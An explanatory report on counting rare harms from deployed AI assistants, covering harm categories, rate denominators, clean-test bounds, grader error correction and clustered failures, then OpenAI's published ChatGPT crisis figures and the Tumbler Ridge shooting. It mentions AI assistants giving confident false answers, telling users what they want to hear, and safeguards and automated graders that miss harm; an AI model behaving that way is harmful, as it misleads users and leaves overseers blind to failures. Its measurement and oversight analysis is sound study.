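# Tracking rare harmful outcomes from deployed AI assistants: harm categories, incident counts and rate thresholds

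## What is counted, and why averages hide rare harms

AI assistants are chatbots and software agents that run on a language model and answer requests from the public or from a company's employees. Most of their answers do no damage, but a small share mislead somebody, leak a private detail or make a bad situation worse. That small share can still be a large number, because language models together receive billions of queries a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). At one billion answers a day, a failure that occurs once in ten thousand answers would occur 100,000 times a day.

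Operators (the companies that run assistants and can see their traffic) track these failures by sampling and labeling real conversations. Researchers test models before release, volunteers and public bodies collect reports of things that went wrong, and some governments now require companies to report the worst cases. Before any of them can publish a rate, they have to decide what counts as a harm, what to divide the count by, and how far to trust a count that may be very small or zero. Some would also set a rate threshold, a stated harm rate above which an operator or regulator must act. Drug regulators and epidemiologists have long dealt with rare events and imperfect tests, and much of the arithmetic below comes from their work.

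### Five kinds of harm

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists twelve risks in its profile of generative AI. These include the four harms that trackers most often look for, under slightly different names.

Confident misinformation is a false answer given with no sign of doubt. NIST calls this confabulation and explains that a language model predicts the next word from statistical patterns in its training data, which often produces true sentences but sometimes produces false ones in the same assured tone. It causes harm when a reader believes the answer and acts on it. In NIST's example, a faulty summary of a patient's records leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

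Discriminatory output is an answer that treats or depicts people worse because of the group they belong to. It includes slurs, stereotypes and differences in quality, such as weaker answers in some languages. Differences in quality are hard to count because the count depends on the baseline. Suppose an assistant gives good tax advice in English and mediocre advice in Tagalog, to people who had no adviser before. The Tagalog speakers are worse off than the English speakers but better off than they were before. NIST limits its examples to cases in which a person ends up worse off than with no AI system. A tracker who uses that baseline will report fewer cases than one who compares groups with each other.

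Data exposure means that private information accidentally reaches someone who should not have it. The leak may come from the model, if it repeats something from its training data, or from the ordinary software around the model.

Over-trust means relying on an assistant more than its reliability or the user's own interests justify. NIST lists it under "human-AI configuration", alongside emotional entanglement. Each answer in such a conversation may be accurate and polite. The problem is how the person uses the answers, so checking each one for errors will not reveal it.

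A fifth group is users in crisis, such as people who are suicidal or psychotic. They are usually in danger before the conversation starts, and the assistant may respond well or badly. The share of users who show signs of crisis therefore doesn't measure how often the assistant responds badly to them. Published figures sometimes give the first number and sometimes the second.

Cases within every category vary widely in severity, which is how bad a harmful outcome is, regardless of how often it happens. For example, confident misinformation includes both a wrong release date for a film and a wrong dose of insulin.

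### Hazard, harm potential, outcome, incident

The most widely used definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, call an event an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. AI hazards, which include near misses, are events or circumstances that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

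The notes to the definitions clarify how to classify many chatbot harms. Psychological harm counts as harm to health. Hate speech, misinformation and damage to a person's reputation fall under rights, and financial loss falls under property. Perset and Aranda also allow small incidents to add up to a serious one, which matters for assistants because many of their errors are minor but frequent.

Chat logs seldom show the outcome, because whatever the user does with an answer usually happens after the conversation ends. Researchers who work from logs therefore tend to measure harm potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to a harmful outcome, whether or not one followed. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) explain the idea with a doctor and a patient in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of people who use Anthropic's assistant Claude. The doctor controls the prescriptions and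 shapes how the patient understands the illness, which creates the potential for harm, but whether harm results depends on how the doctor uses that position. The researchers also searched for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user returning to express regret. They regard the resulting figures as a lower bound, because a person who acts on bad advice may never realize it was bad, or may not return to say so.

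These counts can differ widely. Suppose an assistant has a fault that makes it double the recommended dose of a common painkiller. In one month it gives this answer 10,000 times, 500 people follow it, 20 fall ill, and a newspaper reports one of the illnesses. The fault is a hazard from the start. All 10,000 conversations have harm potential, there are 20 harmful outcomes, and a public database that relies on the press records one incident. Under the OECD definition the other 19 illnesses are also incidents, but nobody has recorded them. Databases also differ in what they include. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes the volunteer-run AI Incident Database as an index of "harms or near harms", so some of its entries would be hazards in OECD terms.

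No formula converts one of these counts into another, because that would require knowing what fraction of risky conversations end in damage. Measuring that fraction requires following people after they leave the chat.

### Choosing a denominator

A rate, or prevalence, is the number of harmful cases divided by a stated denominator. The same events can give rates that differ by a factor of ten, depending on the denominator. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates possible signs of psychosis or mania at about 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages.

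For example, suppose an assistant has one million users in a week, and each holds five conversations of ten messages. That week, 500 users each have one harmful conversation containing four harmful messages.

| Denominator | Harmful cases | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 2,000 | 50,000,000 | 0.004% |
| Conversations | 500 | 5,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Weekly users | 500 | 1,000,000 | 0.05% |

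We can't tell from a weekly rate how many people are affected over a year. Suppose 500 of a million users have a harmful conversation each week. If they are different people every week, 26,000 users, or 2.6%, are affected within a year. If they are the same 500 people, the yearly figure stays at 0.05%, but each of them is affected every week.

Message rates also fall when harmless traffic grows. If the operator attracts programmers who send another 50 million harmless messages a week, the message rate halves, but the 500 people are no better off. Similarly, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) reports that the number of incidents the OECD finds in the news is rising, while their share of all AI-related news events has stayed level.

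The unit of counting also limits what a reviewer can find. OpenAI acknowledges that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across several messages, none of which would look alarming alone. A count of alarming messages misses such a conversation.

Social media companies faced this problem earlier and mostly chose to measure exposure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Pinterest runs every day. It divides views of rule-breaking content by all views, because posts vary widely in how many people see them. For private chats, the nearest equivalent is the number of people affected, which is a reason to report user counts alongside message counts whenever the operator can link messages to users.

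### Two assistants with the same average

Suppose assistant A does one unit of harm in 1% of its answers. Assistant B does 1,000 units of harm in one answer out of 100,000. The unit is arbitrary: one might stand for an hour wasted on a wrong answer, and a thousand for a long stay in hospital. The average harm per answer is

A: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 units

B: 0.00001 × 1,000 = 0.01 units

If two hypothetical assistants, A and B, each give ten million answers a day, A might cause 100,000 small harms and B 100 grave ones. NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Multiplying the two gives A and B equal risk if each grave harm is 1,000 times as severe as a small one.

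If a tester runs A and B on 10,000 prompts each, A should fail about 100 times. In 19 tests out of 20 the count will be between roughly 80 and 120, which gives a decent estimate. For B, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 0.905, so in about nine tests out of ten the tester will see no harm from B. The remaining tests usually contain a single failure, which gives an average of 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 units per answer, ten times the true figure. A test of this size therefore cannot give a nearly correct estimate of B's average harm, because every possible result is either zero or at least ten times too high.

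Developers have made B's pattern more common through alignment, the training that steers a model towards acceptable behaviour. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that alignment makes undesirable responses atypical, pushing them into the tails of the distribution of outputs without necessarily eliminating them. Models also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer one time and a harmful one another time. *Estimating Tail Risks* reports prompts that produced a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. A test that tries each of these prompts once will nearly always miss the harmful answer.

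An average can also mislead by combining conversations with very different risks. Sharma and colleagues found the potential for harm much more often in conversations about relationships than in those about software. Suppose 2% of an assistant's conversations concern relationships and one in 200 of these goes badly, compared with one in 100,000 of the rest. The overall rate is then about one in 9,000, which is roughly 45 times too low for conversations about relationships and 11 times too high for the others. Averages can also hide differences between long and short conversations. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations than in short ones, which are more common and therefore dominate any overall average.

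Publishing rates by severity and by type of conversation is a partial remedy. Sharma and colleagues do this with four severity levels, from none to severe. But each group then contains fewer cases, and the most important group may contain none.

### What a clean test can establish

Suppose that a test of n independent trials finds no harm. If the true rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

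(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* derives the bound in this form for small trials of new treatments. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the equation reduces to np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. The upper bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Assistant B gave 10,000 answers without a failure, so we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. This bound is correct but of little use, because the true rate is thirty times lower. A tester needs three million answers without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million. The test may take even more work than that, because a system that meets the standard can easily fail it. If the system's true rate is one in two million, three million trials will produce 1.5 failures on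 average and have only a 22% chance of producing none. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total to establish the same bound.

The bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety practice, mentions that the rule can assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has. The bound also makes it hard to compare models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) examines a coding fault in which a model writes an ordinary equality check whose running time can leak secret information. Two thousand runs per model typically produced no failure. By the rule of three, each model's failure rate was below 0.15%, but the data could not show whether extra training on secure code had lowered it. To measure a rate to within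 about 10%, a tester needs to observe around a hundred failures, which for assistant B means labelling ten million answers.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how much a clean test result should change a reader's mind by comparing two hypotheses, a harm rate and half that rate. Take 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public safety test. The test comes out clean 59% of the time if the harm rate is one in a thousand, and 77% of the time if it is one in two thousand. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.77, and a ratio of 1 would be no evidence. A reader who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher rate a 44% probability. The same test does well at higher harm rates. Only 138 clean prompts are needed to halve the odds of a 1% harm rate against a 0.5% one, and Kaur therefore objects to critics who call safety benchmarks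 nearly worthless.

The number of prompts required grows in inverse proportion to the rate. Kaur calculates that if testers can run at most 100,000 prompts, a test with no failures cannot halve the odds for any harm rarer than about one in 70,000. Assistant B's rate is lower than that. In a test of 520 prompts, a single failure is stronger evidence than no failures when the rate is below about one in 750, so testers learn more by looking for failures than by collecting passes. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and researchers have begun to extrapolate to such rates from failures that are easier to observe.

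All of this assumes that the test prompts resemble real use and that testers recognise a harm when they see it. Medical reviewers routinely ask about the second assumption. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that recorded no side effects to check how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

### Graders and false alarms

Nobody can read three million conversations, so operators use a grader, which is a language model or other classifier that labels each conversation as harmful or not. Graders miss some harmful conversations and flag some harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the grader flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Precision, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, depends on both rates and on how common the harm is.

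Take a harm with a true rate of 0.07%, and a grader with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. (These figures are invented, and the grader is a good one.) Out of a million conversations:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Harmless | 999 | 998,301 | 999,300 |
| Total | 1,629 | 998,371 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the 1,629 flags are correct, a precision of about 39%. An operator who published the flagged rate would report 0.163%, more than twice the true rate. Overall accuracy is misleading here because a grader that never flagged anything would score 99.93%, higher than this grader's 99.89%.

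If the operator knows how often the grader errs, it can work backwards. Let π be the true rate, r the recall, f the false-positive rate and m the flagged rate. Flags come from harmful conversations that the grader catches and harmless ones that it mislabels, so

m = rπ + f(1 − π)

Collecting the terms in π gives m − f = π(r − f), and therefore

π = (m − f) / (r − f)

With the figures above, (0.0016293 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.0007, which is the true rate. Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it for language-model graders.

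The weak point is f. For a rare harm, m and f are both tiny and nearly equal, and the formula subtracts one from the other. Suppose the grader really has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but the operator has measured it slightly wrong:

| False-positive rate the operator assumes | Corrected estimate of the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.126% |
| 0.10% (correct) | 0.070% |
| 0.15% | 0.014% |
| 0.17% | below zero |

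With an error of 0.05 percentage points in either direction, the highest estimate is nearly nine times the lowest. A mistake about recall has a much smaller effect. If the operator assumes 80% when the true figure is 90%, the estimate rises only from 0.070% to 0.079%.

Errors of that size in f are hard to avoid. If people check 10,000 harmless conversations by hand, they should find about ten false flags, but by chance they could find anywhere from four to sixteen. The estimated harm rate would be 0.137% with four false flags and 0.003% with sixteen. To estimate f to within a tenth of its value, the operator would need to check almost 400,000 harmless conversations.

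Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the same formula. If 0.1% of views went to violating content, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would make about half of all detections false. The Pinterest team therefore tunes its grader mainly to avoid false alarms, and has people check any sudden rise in the measured rate before trusting it. It applies the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate; in the invented example above, the ratio is six tenths. To save labelling effort, the team samples items more often if a separate model scores them as risky, then gives each of them proportionally less weight in the estimate. This puts more real violations in the sample without inflating the rate.

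For many operators, it is less work to have people review a sample of the flags. Reviewing a thousand flags is enough to estimate precision to within about three percentage points, and the true rate equals the flagged rate times precision divided by recall. This calculation doesn't need f, but it still needs recall, which can't be estimated from flags alone because they exclude the harmful conversations the grader missed. Someone has to read conversations that the grader passed, and in this example only about 70 of nearly a million are harmful.

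Automated checks can have low recall. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automated quality gate flagged none of 100 simulated conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model inside the system wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of them. But its scoring sheet had no heading for faults in the shopping cart or the order confirmation, so 113 of the 114 notes on such faults went under "brand voice". The gate also did not use the scores, and failed a conversation only if the software hung or broke a fixed rule.

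No correction can recover the harm rate from a gate that flags neither harmful nor harmless conversations, because r and f are both zero and the formula divides zero by zero. More generally, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator, r − f, is small. A flagged rate of zero is reassuring only if someone has shown that the grader can detect the harm in question.

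### Faults that strike many people at once

The rule of three and the sample sizes above apply only if trials are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. But software often fails in clusters, because one bad update or flawed instruction can reach every user at the same time.

Two more hypothetical assistants each give ten million answers a day and have a long-run harm rate of one in 10,000. The first fails at random and harms about 1,000 people every day. The second causes no harm on 999 days out of 1,000, but on the other day a fault makes a tenth of its answers harmful and harms a million people. An auditor who samples 100,000 answers from one randomly chosen day will almost certainly find harm from the first assistant, but has a 99.9% chance of finding none from the second. The rule of three would then put the second assistant's harm rate below 3 in 100,000,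 which is less than a third of the true long-run rate and thousands of times lower than the rate on the bad day. A larger sample from the same day would not help, so the auditor needs to sample more days.

Test sets also contain clusters. Ten thousand prompts may be 100 scenarios, each worded 100 ways. If all the wordings of a scenario pass or fail together, the test contains 100 independent trials, and a test with no failures gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate instead of 0.03%. Usually the correlation is weaker. Survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of items in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With 100 wordings per scenario and a correlation of only 0.1, the 10,000 prompts are equivalent to about 917 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 0.33%.

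Clusters can also span several companies. NIST uses the term "algorithmic monocultures" for many organisations relying on the same model, which makes them prone to failing together. If a bank, a clinic and a school build their assistants on one model, their results are not three independent tests of it.

Counting is also harder when one fault harms many people. If a fault exposes the chats of 5,000 people, an operator might log 5,000 harmful outcomes while a public database adds one entry. The single entry is legitimate under the OECD's wording, which covers a "series of events". An engineer can use the number of faults to see how often the system breaks, but someone who wants to know how many people were hurt needs the number of harmful outcomes. Anyone who publishes a count should specify which of the two it is.

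Statisticians commonly resample whole groups to keep clusters from making an estimate look too certain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example from a study of scientific peer review, in which a grader judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. Pairs from the same paper are not independent, so the researchers drew 82 papers at random, with repeats allowed, kept all the pairs from each paper together, and recalculated the corrected rate. They did this 10,000 times, varying the grader's assumed error rates each time, and used the spread of the results as the margin of error. An operator could do the same with users, days or software versions in place of papers. But the method can only resample groups already in the data, so the margin of error will not account for a bad day that has not happened yet.

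## ChatGPT users in crisis: published rates and the decision to call the police

In October 2025 OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, published estimates of how many of the assistant's users show signs of a mental health crisis or an unhealthy attachment to it. The estimates cover production traffic, meaning real conversations with a released assistant. Four months later an 18-year-old whose account OpenAI had banned killed eight people in Canada, and public debate shifted from rates to whether staff who read an alarming chat should call the police.

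### Six percentages and their definitions

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports three kinds of sign, each as a share of weekly active users and of messages.

| | Weekly users | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% show "possible signs of mental health emergencies" of this kind | 0.01%, same definition |
| Suicide | 0.15% have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent" | 0.05% contain "explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent" |
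| Emotional reliance | 0.15% show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT" | 0.03%, same definition |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* puts the weekly numbers at 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal intent and 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy bond with the chatbot. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* adds the three groups to get nearly three million. But OpenAI notes that some users belong to more than one group, so the number of separate people could be from 1.2 million to 2.96 million.

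Gizmodo also reports a volume of about 18 billion messages a week, so we can estimate how many worrying messages each of these users sends. For psychosis and mania, 0.01% of 18 billion is 1.8 million messages, or about three a week for each of the 560,000 people. For emotional reliance, the estimate is 4.5 per person. These figures are rough because OpenAI rounds its percentages to two decimal places. A published 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the true number for psychosis and mania could be as low as 1.5 messages per person or as high as 5.

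The same division doesn't work for suicide, because the two figures count different things. The user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal ideation, which means thinking about suicide with or without a plan. Many of the 9 million messages may therefore come from people outside the 1.2 million, so dividing one figure by the other to get 7.5 messages each would be misleading. Gizmodo invites that reading by describing the 0.15% of users as "accounting for 0.05% of messages". If the 1.2 million sent three such messages each, 3.6 million in all, and everyone else who mentioned suicidal thoughts sent two, the remaining 5.4 million messages would come from another 2.7 million people. Then 0.49% of weekly users would show some sign of suicidal thinking, over three times the published 0.15%. OpenAI did not publish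 that share, and it can't be calculated from the two figures alone.

OpenAI decides what counts using detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the features of sensitive conversations and good and bad model replies. The mental health guide ranges from severe symptoms to weaker signals such as an isolated delusion. OpenAI started with psychosis and mania because they are fairly common emergencies with intense symptoms. It did not give depression its own category, reasoning that its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases. The guide to emotional reliance is meant to separate healthy use from exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. A chat log often lacks the information for that judgement. It may not show, for example, whether someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening is turning down invitations to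 do so or has none.

### How often ChatGPT responds badly

All six percentages describe users, not ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI published only comparisons between models on the quality of the answers. It estimated that, in real traffic, the October model gave fewer responses that "do not fully comply with desired behavior" than the version of GPT-5 released in August. OpenAI also ran both versions on sets of difficult conversations and asked clinicians to compare the October model with the older GPT-4o.

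| | Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in poor responses in real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Score on difficult conversations, before and after | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |
| Fall in failures that those scores imply | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Fall in undesired responses according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

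Each set of difficult conversations contains more than 1,000 examples, which OpenAI chose because models were likely to fail on them. If the examples were easy, every model would score near 100% and the company could not tell whether a new one was better. Because of this selection, OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The clinicians' figures are lower than the others for psychosis and emotional reliance, but they have a different baseline. The clinicians may also have applied their own judgement rather than OpenAI's written guides, which the automated graders used.

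Two clinicians reached the same verdict on a response, desirable or undesirable, in 71–77% of cases, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability. Whether that rate is good depends on how many responses the clinicians approved, which OpenAI did not report. If each approved half of them, two clinicians marking at random would agree 50% of the time, and the actual agreement would be roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each approved 80%, they would agree by chance in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, and 71% would be barely better. A score of 92% on the difficult conversations therefore means that the model followed OpenAI's guide in 92% of them. Because clinicians disagree, a given clinician might reject some of those answers and accept some of the other 8%.

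OpenAI did not publish the absolute rate of poor responses before or after the change, so nobody can work out how many people receive one. The table below applies the 65% reduction to the 9 million weekly messages with signs of suicidal thinking, using three invented starting rates.

| Poor responses in August (assumed) | After a 65% reduction | Poor responses per week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% | 315,000 |
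| 1% | 0.35% | 31,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.035% | 3,150 |

All three rows are compatible with what OpenAI published. The starting rate cannot have been above 100%, so the reduction means the new rate cannot be above 35%, which is a very loose limit. The 9% failure rate from the difficult conversations should not be used as the missing rate, because OpenAI selected those conversations for failure. Even an absolute rate would need a breakdown by severity, because a response that does not "fully comply" might omit a helpline number or might explain a method of suicide.

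### Are ChatGPT's users unusually distressed?

Platformer compares OpenAI's numbers with figures from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US advocacy group. Nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year, and 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. OpenAI's 0.15% is much smaller, but it covers one week rather than a year. The yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same users make up the group every week, to 7.8%, if the users are entirely different each week.

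The two populations and definitions also differ. OpenAI's figure covers users of many ages and countries, and counts only those who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It leaves out anyone who is suicidal but does not tell ChatGPT. The comparison therefore can't show whether ChatGPT users are more or less distressed than other people.

A better-matched comparison still wouldn't show whether ChatGPT makes anyone worse, because people may turn to it when they already feel ill. To find out, researchers would have to follow users over time, or compare similar people with and without access to the assistant. Case reports provide some evidence that conversations can go badly. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a *New York Times* investigation that found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations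 with ChatGPT. That figure counts only known cases and can't be read as a share of the 560,000.

### Caveats and outside checks

OpenAI warned that its estimates may change materially as it refines its taxonomies and methods, and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. It also tolerates some false alarms to catch more real cases. When a condition is this rare, false alarms can then make up much of the total, as the arithmetic on graders in the previous section showed. OpenAI published neither the precision nor the recall of its system.

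This makes any future change in the rates hard to interpret. If the share of users with signs of suicidal intent fell from 0.15% to 0.10%, fewer users might be in crisis, or OpenAI might have narrowed its definition or used a grader that raised fewer false alarms. OpenAI has since worked on recognising risks of self-harm and violence that only become clear over many messages, and better detection of this kind would raise the measured rate even if no user were worse off. One remedy would be to run the old and new graders on the same sample of conversations and publish both results.

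Platformer welcomed the publication and asked for updated data within six months to a year, so that outsiders could see whether the changes had reduced the harms. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objected in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) that the only people examining safety systems are those who make money from them. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general issued a joint subpoena in June 2026 for records on, among other things, ChatGPT's treatment of minors and its tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

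Outsiders have also tested ChatGPT, with mixed results. The *Times* investigation, which the MIT Media Lab reproduces on its website, reports that researchers at an MIT lab found the newer model significantly improved in simulated mental health crises. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from October 2026, is much less favourable. The testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parents' accounts and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. ChatGPT offers alerts to parents when its systems and human reviewers detect possible acute distress, but the testers received none.

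Twelve accounts are far too few to measure a rare failure, but enough to cast doubt on a safeguard that is supposed to work most of the time. If 12 independent accounts produce no alert, the 95% upper bound on the alert rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%. The accounts may not be independent, though, because they were all new. If OpenAI's system treats new accounts differently, that alone could explain every missing alert.

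### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

According to authorities cited by Bond, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. She then killed five students and a teacher at a school before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports about 25 injured.

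OpenAI's automated systems had flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, after she described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, as the *Wall Street Journal* first reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes the decision against alerting them to management, while Fortune (2026) attributes it to the group itself. OpenAI banned the account and later said the activity had not met its standard for a referral, which Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, quotes as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not discover until after the shooting.

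Bond reports that the victims' lawyers allege OpenAI's investigators had found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that the head of that team was involved in the decision or that public relations played any part in it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

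In both versions of events, the grader worked in June 2025 and people read what it flagged, so higher recall at that stage would not have changed the decision. OpenAI did fail to detect the second account, and the plaintiffs also blame the decision not to call the police.

It is unclear whether a call would have prevented the shooting. According to the *Journal* article in the AI Incident Database, local police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. The guns that police knew about and the chats that OpenAI knew about might each have looked more serious alongside the other.

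The case also shows a limit of grading only the assistant's replies. OpenAI, which accuses the plaintiffs of quoting Van Rootselaar's conversations selectively, asked federal courts on 7 December 2026 to dismiss the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports the company's statement that ChatGPT turned her down on more than 1,800 occasions and advised her over 500 times to seek professional help. If these figures are right, a grader that checked each reply separately could have recorded well over a thousand good responses to a user who later killed eight people.

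A long run of refusals could itself be a reason to look at an account, and OpenAI now plans to act on a similar signal. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that the company might temporarily suspend an account after several such endings (Constantin 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

### How the test for calling the police changed

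Before the shooting, OpenAI had said that it "may" refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. Most of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal intent were probably a danger only to themselves, so they would not have been referred.

In February 2026, after the shooting, OpenAI wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that it had made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for staff to find a risk of imminent violence. OpenAI said that under the new criteria it would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 if it discovered it today. The letter dated the change to "several months ago", and Global News asked OpenAI for the exact date. The date matters because OpenAI may have adopted the looser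 criteria while Van Rootselaar was still planning the attack. New criteria normally apply only to new flags, so they could not have led staff to her first account unless staff also reviewed earlier bans.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the process in more detail. Automated tools flag an account or conversation, and a trained reviewer examines the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This wording omits "serious physical", and the earlier "may refer" has become "we notify". It is unclear from the published text how much either change affects individual decisions.

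No court has decided whether OpenAI has a legal duty to call the police. British Columbia sued the company in September 2026 for failing to warn them, and Parminder Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that courts have never applied such a duty to an AI company. OpenAI argues in its motion to dismiss that it does not have the special duty that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person.

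### How many cases people can review

OpenAI has described its reviewers of threats to others as a "small team". Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with millions of messages. A rough calculation makes this plausible. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of the 1.2 million weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal intent, they would need 200,000 hours a week, or 5,000 full-time employees. A small team can read only a tiny fraction of these conversations, so automated systems have to select which ones.

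The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* found that OpenAI seldom replied when the campaign group reported harmful content. This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI may have read reports it didn't answer.

OpenAI's referrals of ChatGPT users to the police have risen sharply. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them* summarises a *Journal* article that put the usual number at 15 to 30 a year. Some staff had pushed for more referrals, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI made more than 200. At that pace it would make over 800 in a year, at least about 27 times the earlier upper figure of 30.

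OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. It did not disclose how many led to arrests or charges, how many concerned specific targets, or how many users or conversations they came from (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The rise could reflect the looser test, better detection, more users or a combination.

One of the two news reports that OpenAI linked in support of its claim shows how hard it can be to classify a referral as correct or false. Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer whom they accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had sent the information to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty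 and argues that investigators received only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life, or it may have led to nearly two months in custody for a man who never intended to kill him.

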